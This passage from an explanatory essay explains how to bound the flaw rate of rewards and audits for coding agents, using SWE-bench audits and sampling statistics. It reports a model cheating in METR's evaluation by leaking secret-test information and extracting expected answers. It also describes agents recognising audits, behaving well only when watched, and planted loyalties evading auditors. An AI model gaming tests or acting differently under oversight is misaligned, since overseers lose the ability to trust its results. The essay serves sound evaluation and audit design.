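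The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems in that set. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the audit was much better suited to finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept faulty code. It therefore gives little idea of how often an agent could pass with a wrong solution, which matters more for a hidden security flaw.

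OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

SWE-bench Verified is an evaluation, and none of this shows that a developer used its tests as a reward. But rewards built from similar tests are likely to have similar errors. Training would then reinforce a remembered function name and penalise a correct repair that used a different name, and developers could not detect the error from the test results alone. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with the newer SWE-bench Pro. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and found serious faults in about 30% of them.

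Errors in the other direction can be even larger. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length, in human working time, of software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

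| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement, partly because only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes. Still, the first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, even though both are based on the same work by the model.

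This too was an evaluation, so it did not change the model. In training, a grader that checked only the final result would fully reward each successful cheat, as in the last row. Developers could get closer to the first row by inspecting attempts as METR did, but training would still reinforce any cheat the inspection missed.

### What 300 clean cases show

Reviewers of a real system can't plant every kind of fault, so they also need to sample its ordinary work. For example, a specialist might examine 300 randomly chosen changes that earned the coding agent a reward and find no security flaws. The sample excludes changes the evaluator rejected because it is meant to measure how often the feedback rewards flawed code.

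If a share p of the rewarded changes are flawed, the chance that 300 random ones are all sound is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. If the flaw rate were 1% or more, the sample would therefore contain at least one flawed change more than 95% of the time, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n clean cases give an upper bound of 3/n. If the specialist finds one flaw in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

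A 1% rate could still mean 100 rewarded flaws in 10,000 changes. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the specialist would have to examine about 3,000 changes and find no flaws. At the $2,000 per inspection assumed earlier, that would cost $6 million, compared with $600,000 for the first 300.

The bound also assumes that the specialist finds every flaw in the sample. If the specialist catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes roughly 1%/s. If an auditor just reruns the evaluator's tests, s is zero for the flaws those tests miss, so the auditor learns nothing about those flaws, however many changes pass.

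| What is true of the audit | Bound from 300 clean cases |
|---|---|
| The auditor catches every flaw | 1% |
| The auditor catches 60% of flaws | 1.7% |
| The auditor catches 20% of flaws | 5% |
| The auditor has the same blind spots as the evaluator | None for flaws in those blind spots |
| The sample contains 30 changes of each of ten kinds | 9.5% for each kind |
| The agent recognises 90% of the audited cases and behaves well in them | 9.5% |

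The reviewer can estimate s by planting flaws in the sample without telling the specialist which ones they are. If a program does the auditing, the reviewer can test it on labelled records of real behaviour. METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 tasks for this purpose, because there was little public data on the accuracy of such monitors. With either method, s may be lower for flaws unlike those in the test.

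Failures can be concentrated in one kind of task. The feedback might fail on every change to payment code and nowhere else, with such changes making up one in a thousand. A random sample of 300 changes then has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The 1% bound is still correct, since the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the feedback fails every time for a customer who uses the agent only for payment code. A reviewer who suspected payment code could find the problem by checking a single payment change.

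Testers often don't know where to look for failures. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors never detected a planted loyalty with any of five standard prompting techniques until they knew whom the model favoured, even when they knew the condition that triggered it. Sampling separately from each important kind of work helps, but the table shows that with 30 cases of each kind, the agent could fail on nearly one change in ten of any kind and still pass.

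An audit can miss failures if the agent notices that it is being audited. Suppose a reviewer audits 300 cases. If the agent recognises every one and behaves well in it, all 300 will be clean whatever its usual failure rate. If it recognises 90%, only about 30 cases provide evidence of how it usually behaves. The reviewer can't easily measure the share it recognises. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and was considerably aware of its situation, though this doesn't establish that it behaved better as a result. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so visible, and would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since it might have learned to evade detection. The safest sample is work the agent has already finished in normal use, because the reviewer can choose the cases after the agent can no longer change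 them.

The bound applies only to the version of the agent that did the work. If developers fix the flaws an audit exposed and the agent then passes the same 300 cases, they have shown little more than that the fixes worked, so they need a fresh sample. They should also keep the specialist's verdicts on the new sample out of training, for the same reason they hold back some readings of the model's reasoning.

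### A reviewer's checklist

1. Which latent variable does the test concern, and how do the experimenters know its value in each case?
2. Did anybody confirm that the planted flaws or behaviours are really there?
3. Could that knowledge have reached the training data, the reward, or the people who tuned the method?
4. Could a detector pass by noticing something irrelevant, such as a name?
5. Did the evaluator judge outputs from the trained system, or only from the starting one?
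6. What share of known failures does the auditor catch, and does the auditor have information or time that the evaluator lacked?
7. How many cases of each important kind did the sample contain?
8. Could the system tell which cases somebody would audit?
9. Who chose the cases, and who could block the results? (METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published account, though METR says it changed no conclusions.)

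If the answers are satisfactory, the reviewer can sign a statement such as "With 95% confidence, at most about 1.7% of the changes rewarded in September contained a security flaw, assuming that our specialists catch 60% of such flaws." A developer can use this statement to decide, for instance, that the agent may edit an internal website but not the payment system. The statement doesn't cover the next version of the agent or kinds of code that were absent in September.

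For a system that answers questions, the reviewer also needs cases that the evaluator gets wrong, because only those can distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator.
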